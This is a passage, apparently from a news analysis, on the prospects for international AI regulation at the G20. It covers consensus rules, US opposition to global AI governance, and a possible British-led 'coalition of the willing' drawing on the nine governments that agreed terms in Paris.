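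The G20 is an awkward place to settle that, because its leaders usually adopt texts by consensus and the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. "Ratify" suggests a treaty, which national parliaments would normally have to approve, but leaders at a summit can only endorse a text. The National reports that the British government has also spoken of a regulatory "coalition of the willing". A coalition could agree on firmer terms, as nine governments did in Paris. Besides Britain, three of those nine are G20 members (Canada, France and Japan), and they are natural candidates to join. The coalition would probably begin without the United States and China, where developers train almost all the most capable models.
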